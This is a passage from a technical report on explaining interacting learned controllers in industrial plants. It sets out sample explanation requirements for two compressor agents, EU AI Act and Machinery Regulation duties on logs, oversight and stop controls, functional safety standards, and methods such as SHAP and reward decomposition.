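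The evidence for the rows varies. The evidence on operators comes directly from questioning and observing them in the Swedish studies. The rows for process engineers and managers rest mainly on the REHAU interviews. The maintenance row rests mainly on ABB's project experience and the EXPLAIN guidebook's account of vibration analysts, who look for early signs of machine failure. None of these works includes an interview with a safety engineer, so that row is inferred from what the job involves.

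The sources also disagree about what operators find useful. Two REHAU interviewees thought graphs and dashboards were not useful to operators, while the Swedish operators plotted variables all the time. The work itself may differ, since many REHAU operators look after one machine and the Swedish operators monitor a process from a control room. But none of the REHAU interviewees was working as an operator at the time, though two had been operators earlier in their careers, so the observations in Sweden are better evidence of what operators use.

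People in the same role also differ. The REHAU interviewees expected new operators to welcome explanations. They expected experienced operators to skip the obvious explanations, but to demand more depth when the agent had found something the operators had missed. The process engineer warned that adapting explanations to each operator would make things much harder for the team leaders and engineers who come to help.

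### What several agents add

Each of these field studies concerns a single model, and the models that operators tried made forecasts or detected anomalies but did not control anything. Applying the findings to several agents that set valves or compressors is therefore an extrapolation. Operators will probably still want short answers, causes and past cases, but they will have at least three more questions.

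Operators need to know who or what made a change. If a model only forecasts, they know that any change in the plant came from a colleague or the existing controls. In the compressor plant, a rise in output could come from agent A, agent B, a fallback controller or a person. The power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN project wanted AI to raise alerts and leave the judgement to them. If agents act on their own, operators need to know what the agents have already done before deciding whether to intervene.

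*Who yielded?* A trend chart doesn't show that an agent has held back. If B does nothing while the pressure falls, it may have left the shortage to A, failed to detect it, or lost its connection. The operator should wait in the first case and intervene in the other two. The agents may also each leave the shortage to the other, which is as dangerous as both responding.

*What happens next?* The forecast graph that the Swedish operators designed would need to include the agents' reactions. If an operator plans to cut one compressor by 2 units, a forecast that keeps everything else constant will show the pressure falling. But the other compressor's agent may respond to the fall and cancel it.

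Searching for past cases also becomes harder, because the search would have to match the agents' versions and operating modes as well as the sensor readings. A case from before engineers retrained agent B may no longer be a good guide.

Several agents also make it harder to keep explanations short. The REHAU process engineer thought an operator could deal with at most four rules in a given situation. If two agents each supply four rules, the operator gets eight, not counting any explanation of how the agents affected each other.

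### Turning a need into a requirement

An explanation requirement is a testable statement of who must learn what, when, in what form and how accurately. "Operators should understand the agents" is a reasonable aim but not a requirement, because nobody can test whether a system meets it.

The EXPLAIN researchers began by writing each need as a question that a user might ask. For example, answering "Has it happened before?" requires past cases, and answering "How certain is the model prediction?" requires a range around the forecast. These questions already rule out some methods. If operators ask about causes, even an accurate ranking of sensors won't meet the need.

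The template that Heider and colleagues tried at REHAU has seven questions to put to each role:

1. How much explanation do you want?
2. How do people in the same role differ?
3. How many rules can the model contain before it is too large?
4. How complex can the conditions of a rule be?
5. Do you need to know why a rule applies up to one value and not another?
6. How complex can the conclusion of a rule be?
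7. What do you want to know about how the model was trained?

The questions are meant for a model made of learned if-then rules, and the answers led to design choices. The interviewees preferred conditions that give a simple interval for each input, and wanted only three or four inputs to strongly affect any one recommendation. Nobody needed an answer to the fifth question to run the machines, so the developers could choose the training algorithm freely. Questions 3 to 6 are of little use for a neural network, and none of the seven is about other agents.

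A framework from the Politecnico di Milano and the University of Bergamo covers several agents explicitly. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, describe an explanation E by four elements: the event or behaviour to explain (X), the people who need the explanation (G), the measurable circumstances (C) and the means of producing it (M). A requirement then sets a minimum quality:

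Q_E(M) ≥ ε

Here Q_E(M) is the measured quality of the explanation that M produces, and ε is the threshold that the people in G choose.

The framework has four levels. At level 1 the system ignores the need for explanation, and at level 2 it recognises the need and records the relevant circumstances. Level 3 adds explanations of particular events, and level 4 adds explanations of average behaviour. With several agents, explanations at levels 3 and 4 must take account of every agent's partial view. In the compressor plant, a report based only on agent A's log would not meet this requirement, even if it described A perfectly.

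The worked example is set in a hospital, where a robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit. Sensors record the position of both, the robot's speed and the nurse's fatigue. A program combines these records to predict who will get the kit and estimates how much each factor affected the prediction. The nurse can use the explanation to decide whether to give up on the kit and do something else, a decision similar to who should yield in a plant.

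Bersani and colleagues suggest two ways to measure the quality of explanations, but neither reliably detects wrong ones. In the first, users rate sample explanations from 1 to 5, and the average has to exceed a threshold such as 4. Users can give a high rating to an explanation that is clear but wrong, though. The second generates several explanations of the same event and checks how much they vary. Explanations that all make the same mistake would pass. A plant therefore needs a separate test of fidelity.

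A requirement is more useful if engineers can trace an agent's actual decisions back to it. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with user stories and system stories. A user story is a short statement of what somebody wants and why, and a system story adds the conditions under which the software should behave in a certain way. For compressor A, a system story might read:

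*Given that the tank pressure is at least 5% below normal and B has not claimed the shortage, when A adopts the goal of restoring the pressure, then the plan "raise output" is applicable.*

Developers build the agent to record, for each decision, what triggered it, which beliefs and criteria the agent used, what the agent did, and the identifier of the relevant story. When a user asks why the agent chose a plan, the program finds the record, looks up the story and checks whether the decision complied with it. It then explains the choice using the agent's beliefs and the story. Monitoring software also checks decisions continuously, so engineers can discover a violation before a user asks about it.

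Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrated the method on a toy problem in which an agent decides where to get coffee. Their prototype detected a range of errors they had planted. The method suits agents with explicit goals, beliefs and plans, which a learned neural network lacks. Engineers could still check a learned controller's actions against the story above. If A raised its output after B had claimed the shortage, the check would reveal the violation but not the reason for it.

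### A sample requirement for two agents

The following requirement is for the invented compressor plant. The numbers are illustrative, and a real plant would have to derive its own from its process.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Audience | The control-room operator on shift, who knows the compressors but has no training in machine learning |
| Trigger | The tank pressure moves 5% or more away from normal |
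| Content | At most three sentences and one pressure graph, covering: which agents changed their output in the first 30 seconds, when and by how much; which agents held back; the main reason for each choice, or "reason unknown"; and the expected pressure over the next three minutes, including the agents' expected reactions |
| Deadline | On the operator's screen within 45 seconds of the trigger |
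| Fidelity | Agents, times and amounts match the control log in every event. When engineers remove the stated reason in a simulator, the agent chooses differently in at least 48 of 50 events of each kind. The pressure forecast is within 2 percentage points of the simulated result in at least 45 of 50 |
| Test | Engineers run 200 simulated events, 50 each in which only A responds, only B responds, both respond and neither responds. Twelve operators who did not help with the design then each read explanations of eight events, for 30 seconds per event, and state who acted, who held back and what the pressure will do. At least 90% of the answers to each question must be correct |

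In Bersani and colleagues' terms, this is a level 3 requirement for multiple agents. X is the agents' joint response, G is the operator, and C includes both agents' observations. Several thresholds replace the single ε, so a clear display cannot compensate for a false reason.

The trigger is a change in pressure because a trigger based on the agents' actions would miss the case in which neither agent responds. The deadline is based on the roughly three minutes between both agents responding and the high-pressure alarm. An explanation that appears after 45 seconds leaves the operator a little over two minutes to read it and act.

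The four kinds of event have separate thresholds because an overall average could hide a failure in the rarest one. With a single threshold of 95% for all 200 events, an explainer could pass despite giving the wrong reason in 10 of the 50 events in which both agents respond. The threshold for stated reasons is below 100% because an agent sometimes has two sufficient reasons, and removing one of them does not change its decision even though the explanation was correct.

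The explainer must be allowed to answer "reason unknown", or developers will be under pressure to display a plausible guess. Engineers should also count how often this answer appears, since an explainer could avoid ever stating a false reason by always giving it. The EXPLAIN guidebook warns that operators often don't distinguish between the AI and the software that explains it, so one bad guess could make them lose trust in both.

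The test with operators will probably be the hardest part to arrange. Hashmati and colleagues found three operators for their final evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues found five for the counterfactual interface. The test also measures only whether operators understand the explanation, and understanding it doesn't guarantee better decisions. The simulated events are easier to organise, but they need a model of the tank, the current policies of both agents, and records of what each agent observed, timed by the same clock.

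## What regulators and safety standards require

No European law is as specific as that requirement. Two EU laws come closest, one on AI and one on machinery, but most of the relevant duties in both have not yet taken effect. Technical standards and government guidance add detail but are mostly voluntary.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. The Act binds providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that trains agents for its own plant can be both.

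The Act can classify an industrial agent as high-risk in two ways. First, Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list paper mills or ordinary factories. Second, Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale.

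*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension.

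These duties do not apply to systems on the market or in use before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining an agent on new data would count as such a change.

The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component, and this change matters more for plants than the delay. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

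Most of the learned controllers described so far are meant to save energy or hold a process steady. For example, the Darmstadt agent reduces heating costs, and the compressor agents maintain air pressure. Under the new wording, such agents are high-risk only if their failure would be dangerous. A company could argue that a failure of the compressor agents would not be dangerous, because a relief valve and an automatic shutdown protect the tank whatever the agents do. A plant with good conventional protection may therefore have no duty under the Act to make its agents explainable, although its operators would still want to know why the pressure is swinging.

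The definition also fits interacting agents badly. When both compressors respond to the same shortage, neither agent has failed or malfunctioned. Even if the resulting surplus were dangerous, each supplier could conclude that its own agent is not a safety component. A single supplier that sold both agents as one system would find it harder to ignore their joint effect. The Act gives no clear rule on whether cooperating agents count as one AI system or several, so the answer may depend on how the suppliers package them.

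### Logs, instructions and human oversight

For agents that are high-risk, the main duties are in Articles 12, 13 and 14, which the Omnibus did not amend.

Article 12, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

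The Act prescribes specific log entries for only one use, remote biometric identification. Article 12(3), as reproduced by DATUREX (2024), requires those logs to include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For a compressor agent, the provider has to decide what is relevant to record. A log of A's pressure readings and actions might be enough to comply, even if it did not record what B was doing or use the same clock as B's log. An investigator would then have no reliable way to tell which agent responded first, even though both logs were lawful.

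Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

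Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

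These articles don't clearly entitle an operator to an explanation of each decision. An operator who doesn't know why an agent opened a valve can hardly judge whether to override it, which suggests that effective oversight requires explanations. But Article 13 requires information about explanation features only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", which fits a weaker duty better. A provider could probably comply by supplying clear instructions, honest accuracy figures and a good display of the process, as long as operators could use these to recognise when the agent was going wrong.

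A stop button for one agent may also not help much. If an operator halts agent A during a shortage, agent B keeps acting, and the tank's state depends on both agents. Article 14 applies to each high-risk system, so it does not clearly require a control that stops both agents together unless they count as one system.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

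The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure (point 2). A household that loses its heating because of a decision based on a utility's AI therefore cannot demand an explanation under this article. The article also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because of Annex I, which excludes safety components in industrial products.

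Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that some warehouses use to allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. If a manager cut a warehouse worker's shifts because a scheduling agent had rated her as slow, she could probably ask for an explanation under Article 86. If another agent had kept her waiting by routing vehicles badly, a useful explanation would have to include that agent too, but Article 86 refers to the role of "the AI system", in the singular.

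### Where the AI Act mentions other systems

The Act addresses interaction in a few places, mostly in duties to document and monitor. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with external hardware or software, including other AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers, when they monitor a system after sale, to analyze its interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

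Article 72 is the most promising of these provisions for the compressor plant, because the swings appear only when both agents are running. But A's provider would need data about B to analyse the swings, and B's provider may be a competitor.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. In general, they must do so as soon as they have established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. With several agents, each provider could doubt that its own system was the cause, as the counterfactual test on the compressors showed. Until they have informed the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining an agent immediately after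 an incident could be such an alteration.

The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a new list of codes for the kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine. The code covers emerging technologies that the other codes don't. It ensures that an assessor has claimed the relevant expertise, but it adds no duty to explain how agents behave together.

### Machinery under its own rules

The Omnibus changed the Act so that Articles 12 to 14 no longer apply directly to most AI in machinery. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements to the machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 to 14. These additions must also reflect the articles on quality management, keeping logs,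 monitoring after sale and reporting incidents. They have to apply by 2 August 2028.

KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the lawmakers wanted to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, and that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230: What the Digital Omnibus on AI Changes*).

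The list of articles that the Commission must reflect omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Machinery law mainly binds manufacturers, so a factory that only uses a machine with high-risk AI may have no equivalent duty to assign trained overseers or keep the logs.

Other industrial products, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, stay in Section A. In the invented plant, the tank is pressure equipment and the compressors are machinery, so an AI safety component for the tank could fall directly under Articles 12 to 14, while one for a compressor would follow the machinery rules. The Commission may limit the Act's duties for Section A products where the product's own law offers equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

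### What machines must tell operators

The European Union's machinery law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, after an official correction changed the date from 14 January. Until then the older Machinery Directive remains in force, and machines placed on the market under it can still be sold after that date.

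The regulation comes closer than the AI Act to requiring an explanation for operators. Where relevant, a machine that has some degree of autonomy and "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must inform operators, in terms they can understand, of the actions it plans and the reasons for them. Operators include the people who install, adjust, maintain, clean and repair the machine as well as those who run it.

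The duty has several limits. It appears among the ergonomic principles, whose purpose is to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress. It covers planned actions, but the operators in the Swedish studies mostly wanted to know what had caused a past event. The regulation sets no measure of accuracy. Even if both compressor agents accurately announced their plans and reasons, neither message would warn of the surplus.

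The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover any behaviour that a machine acquired through machine learning, or only that of machines that keep changing after sale. The rules on risk assessment refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which fits the narrower reading. If that reading prevails, a manufacturer could avoid the duty to communicate by freezing its agents' policies, even though a frozen neural network is no easier to understand than one that is still learning.

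An outside body must assess machine-learning components that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The same applies to systems of this kind that manufacturers build into machines.

### Records and stop controls for machinery

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs safety functions. The data must remain available for one year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

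Both periods are longer than the AI Act's six months, but the records are "exclusively" for demonstrating that the machine conforms to the regulation when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision doesn't give an operator or the plant's own investigators the right to see them. An agent that adjusts pressure to save energy and performs no safety function doesn't need the one-year record. A company that wants usable records of such agents should therefore require them in the purchase contract.

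Another requirement, more useful to investigators, is that a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If agent B's policy is part of that software, engineers could use this evidence to tell whether an event happened before or after B was retrained.

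The control system must keep an autonomous machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Changes the machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, must not lead to hazardous situations.

The regulation is also clearer than the AI Act about several machines working together. It treats them as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to function "as an integral whole" for the same purpose. The manufacturer's risk assessment must then include "risks resulting from interactions between machinery". Stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous.

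Two compressors that feed one tank plausibly form such a whole, but a supplier could object that separately trained agents control them. The company that combined them may also have to take on the manufacturer's duties, because the regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes those who build machinery for their own use. Even then, assessing the risks of interaction is different from explaining an interaction to an operator, since a manufacturer might remove the risk with a pressure limit and leave the swings unexplained.

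### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The second edition dates from 2010, and IEC committees have been preparing a third. The standard is voluntary in itself, but laws, contracts and other standards often refer to it.

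IEC 61508 classifies safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. At SIL 1 this probability is between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level divides both limits by ten. Engineers can then estimate how often an accident will happen:

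accident frequency ≈ demand frequency × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the automatic shutdown on the air tank has a failure probability of 0.01, and ordinary control problems call on it once in ten years. The estimated accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. If the two agents' swings instead trigger the shutdown once a year, the estimate rises to 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years, although the shutdown is as reliable as before. (If they triggered it every month, engineers would have to use a different calculation, for functions that act frequently.)

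The shutdown works whatever the cause of the high pressure, so this approach does not depend on explaining either agent. That is a strong reason to rely on independent protection rather than explanations to prevent accidents. But the engineers still have to justify the demand frequency, which depends on how the agents behave together. Testing A and B separately could show almost no demands, because the surplus occurs only when both respond. For this estimate, IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, prohibits engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years.

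IEC 61508 offers little support for AI within the safety function itself. A table of software design techniques in the 2010 edition marks AI-based fault correction as not recommended for SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to develop one, AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly, and AI with no effect on it. The compressor agents belong in the indirect category if their swings can trigger the shutdown. The technical report also sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them, and discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk.

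TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so plants that deployed agents before then had no published version to follow.

### Standards for explanations and transparency

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes what different groups may want from explanations of AI systems and which approaches could provide them. It can help an engineer choose a method for a particular audience, but it does not set minimum requirements for explanations in industry.

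IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the professional association IEEE, makes transparency easier to specify. It treats users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts as separate audiences, and gives each a scale from 0 to 5. The scale for users shows how demanding the higher levels are:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works, with example scenarios |
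| 2 | The same kind of information as interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity, on request |
| 4 | An answer to what the system would do in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context |

A buyer could require level 4 for control-room operators, who have asked for ways to test changes before making them, and a different level for investigators. However, two agents from different suppliers could each reach level 3 without either explaining their combined effect.

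Neither document gives a company a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards do, once the Commission has published their references in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Omnibus, machinery manufacturers may for now use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that high-risk AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

### Guidance from nine agencies

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary, but it deals with plants more directly than the AI Act does. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They note that current international AI standards mostly cover IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology.

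The agencies recommend logging AI decisions for compliance and forensic analysis, under an AI identity distinct from the usual machine and user identifiers. An investigator can then tell an agent's command from an operator's. The agencies don't recommend a separate identity for each agent, so a plant could follow the guidance by logging both compressor agents' commands as "AI" and still be unable to tell which agent issued a command. In an example about predictive maintenance, the audit trail contains all the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. Building such a trail for agents that also exchange messages is a separate problem.

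The guidance is unusually firm on language models, stating that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because AI may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. This does not rule out a language-model agent that searches maintenance logs or drafts a recommendation, but a false recommendation could also lead an operator to make an unsafe decision.

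CISA and its partners are more cautious about explanation methods. They encourage plants to explore interpretable models and explanation tools, and suggest that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. But they note that existing tools are meant to help developers understand a model, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for operational technology. A plant therefore shouldn't treat buying an explanation tool as evidence that its operators can understand the agents.

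The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises this as including a person in critical decisions, a weaker requirement than having a person approve every valve movement. A controller that sets valves directly, like the one at ENEOS Materials, would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the guidance. The guidance also recommends that plants define thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and ask vendors for a way to disable AI features.

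The guidance gives little separate attention to interacting agents. It mentions that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, and it recommends an inventory of AI components and other components that rely on them. Such an inventory could show that two agents share a tank, but it would not record how they respond to each other.

### Duties to explain, record and permit intervention

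| Instrument and status | Explain | Record | Permit intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems: binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I, Section A) | Deployers must be able to interpret the output. The individual right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Overseers can disregard, override or stop the system |
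| Machinery Regulation: binding from 20 January 2027 | Where relevant, autonomous self-evolving machines tell operators what they will do and why | Safety-related decisions of such machines for one year; interventions and safety software versions for five | Correction possible at all times for such machines; stop controls cover linked equipment where necessary |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation: binding by 2 August 2028 | Must reflect Article 13 of the AI Act | Must reflect Articles 12 and 19 | Must reflect Article 14 |
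| IEC 61508: voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | No duty to explain individual control decisions | Documentation of how engineers specified, built and tested the safety functions | Protection acts automatically, whatever the agents do |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469: information only | Discusses explainability as a property that affects risk | No duty | No duty |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254: voluntary | Approaches suited to different audiences | No duty | No duty |
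| IEEE 7001: voluntary | Levels from basic information to continuous explanation | Levels of recorded evidence for investigators | No duty |
| Guidance from CISA and partners: voluntary | Explore interpretable models and explanation tools | Inputs, outputs and decisions, under a distinct AI identity | A human in the loop, with a return to conventional or manual control |

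## Explaining a single learned controller

CISA and its partners left open whether explanation tools made for developers would be adequate in a plant. Most of these tools explain one controller at a time, and methods for explaining several agents build on them. Single-controller tools can show which readings influenced a decision, what the action was expected to achieve, and what a different action would have led to. Engineers can instead write the controller's behaviour as readable rules.

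### Which readings mattered

Feature attribution starts from the trained policy, the readings at the moment of the decision, and a set of background readings for comparison. SHAP, a widely used method, begins with background values for every reading, replaces them with the actual readings one at a time, and records how far each replacement moves the output. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The score of reading *j* is

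φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of readings, S is a set of readings that does not include *j*, and f(S) is the average output when only the readings in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the readings in S come before *j*, and Σ adds up the results for every possible S.

Suppose a compressor's policy has two inputs and sets the load to 40% on average. Low pressure alone raises the load to 70%, a high demand forecast alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 90%. Pressure adds 30 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its score is the average, 35. The forecast adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 50, the rise from 40% to 90%. The operator sees a long bar for pressure and a shorter one for the forecast.

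Bezold and colleagues used SHAP, among other methods, in their compressed-air study. They built their simulator from two weeks of measurements at a tool factory with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The reward penalised electricity costs, pressure above the target, and excessive switching of the fixed-speed compressor. The team trained policies for one compressor and for three, with demand forecasts 5 to 25 seconds ahead.

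The simulated energy saving of about 4% comes from one representative day of recorded demand. The agent achieved it by holding the pressure lower on average than the installed controller did, while staying under the 8 bar limit.

The team examined the policy in three ways:

- **Test situations.** They held the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand, smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three, as further machines came on.
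- **Gradients.** For 800 random states, they calculated how much a very small change in each input would change the output. Pressure had the most influence in every configuration.
- **SHAP.** They scored 120 states against 1,024 background states. Pressure again came first. In extreme cases the scores made physical sense, since very low pressure pushed output up and a forecast of no demand pushed it down.

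SHAP and gradients mostly agreed. But with three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor above the first forecast value, and the gradients reversed that order. Both rankings can be correct, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and SHAP measures the effect of replacing a typical value with the actual one. An operator who sees only one ranking would not know that it depends on the method.

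Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to an agent after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked one compressor's load as the most important input, and they conclude that attributions are informative only once the policy is reasonably good. But SHAP may have accurately described a bad policy. The team judged explanations mainly by whether they were physically plausible, which can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a correct explanation of a badly trained agent.

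The SHAP scores also apply to the sum of all the compressors' settings, so they can explain why the agent supplied more air, but not why it used the second compressor instead of the third.

With a second agent, that choice of compressor is often exactly what the operator asks about. Even if agent A receives agent B's output as a reading, A's attribution doesn't explain why B chose it. The background data cause another problem. If engineers retrain B and low pressure becomes rarer, new background data will give A's decisions different scores although A's network hasn't changed. (Researchers also use the SHAP formula to score whole agents instead of readings, as a way of dividing responsibility.)

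### Which goals the action served

Reward decomposition shows the trade-off behind a choice. It uses Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Some agents learn Q-values and choose the action with the highest one. But *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that a single Q-value doesn't show the factors for and against an action.

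The method has four steps:

1. Before training, the designers split the reward into named parts, such as energy and pressure.
2. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part, often with one network that branches near the output.
3. The agent adds up the parts and chooses the action with the highest total.
4. To explain the choice, software compares two actions part by part: Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂).

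*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that the split is exact for the true Q-values if the reward is a weighted sum of its parts, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

In an invented example, a controller can start a second compressor now (action 1) or wait (action 2):

| | Energy | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
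| Action 1: start now | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Action 2: wait | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| Difference | −2 | +5 | +3 |

Action 1 scores 3 higher because a pressure gain of 5 outweighs an energy loss of 2. An operator could see this as two sets of bars, a display that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) calls "reward bars".

A process engineer can also ask how much the choice depends on the weights. If pressure counted *w* times as much, the totals would be −4 − w and −2 − 6w, which are equal at w = 0.4. The agent would start the compressor unless the engineer cut the weight of pressure by more than 60%. This calculation assumes that the agent keeps its present policy afterwards, though retraining with the new weight would probably change it.

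*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by splitting each part over time. An operator could then see whether the pressure gain of 5 is expected within a minute or after the shift ends.

The bars are only as accurate as the agent's estimates, so if the agent misjudges the future, they will show a trade-off that never happens. The bars also show only the parts that the designers named. In Darmstadt, they might have shown how the reward weights affected the heating agent, but not that forecasts were missing.

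When another agent acts, each part also depends on that agent's policy, so A's pressure score of −1 could be far too high after engineers retrain B. If the agents share a penalty, as the three buildings in PowerGridworld do, a long pressure bar may reflect another agent's expected actions.

### What another action would have done

Engineers can use counterfactual simulation to answer questions such as "Why didn't it wait?" The engineer restores the recorded state in a simulator, replaces the agent's action for one or more steps, and then lets the policy take over again. The operator sees the actual and alternative process trajectories on one chart. The result depends on how accurate the simulator is and on using the same outside disturbances in both runs.

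In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined this method with feature attribution and reward decomposition in a system that answers questions in ordinary language. They tested it on a standard simulated process in which two pumps feed four tanks and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. A single learned controller sets both pump voltages every 20 seconds to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

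TalkToAgent is a team of five language-model agents, but it explains only one controller. A coordinator reads the question and picks a method, and an explainer describes the resulting charts. A coder writes any program the answer needs, an evaluator checks that the program does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests corrections.

The coder can split an existing reward function into parts, and the system then simulates the future to calculate each part's value. Engineers can therefore apply reward decomposition to an already trained agent if they have its reward function and a simulator.

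The system offers three kinds of counterfactual. A user can fix an action for some time, for example by setting pump 1 to 2.5 volts. A user can also ask for more "conservative" or "aggressive" behaviour, which the system turns into a number α:

new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

If a pump is at 2 volts and the agent originally raised it to 4, a conservative version with α = 0.3 raises it to 2.6. Finally, the user can ask for a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings, and the coder writes it.

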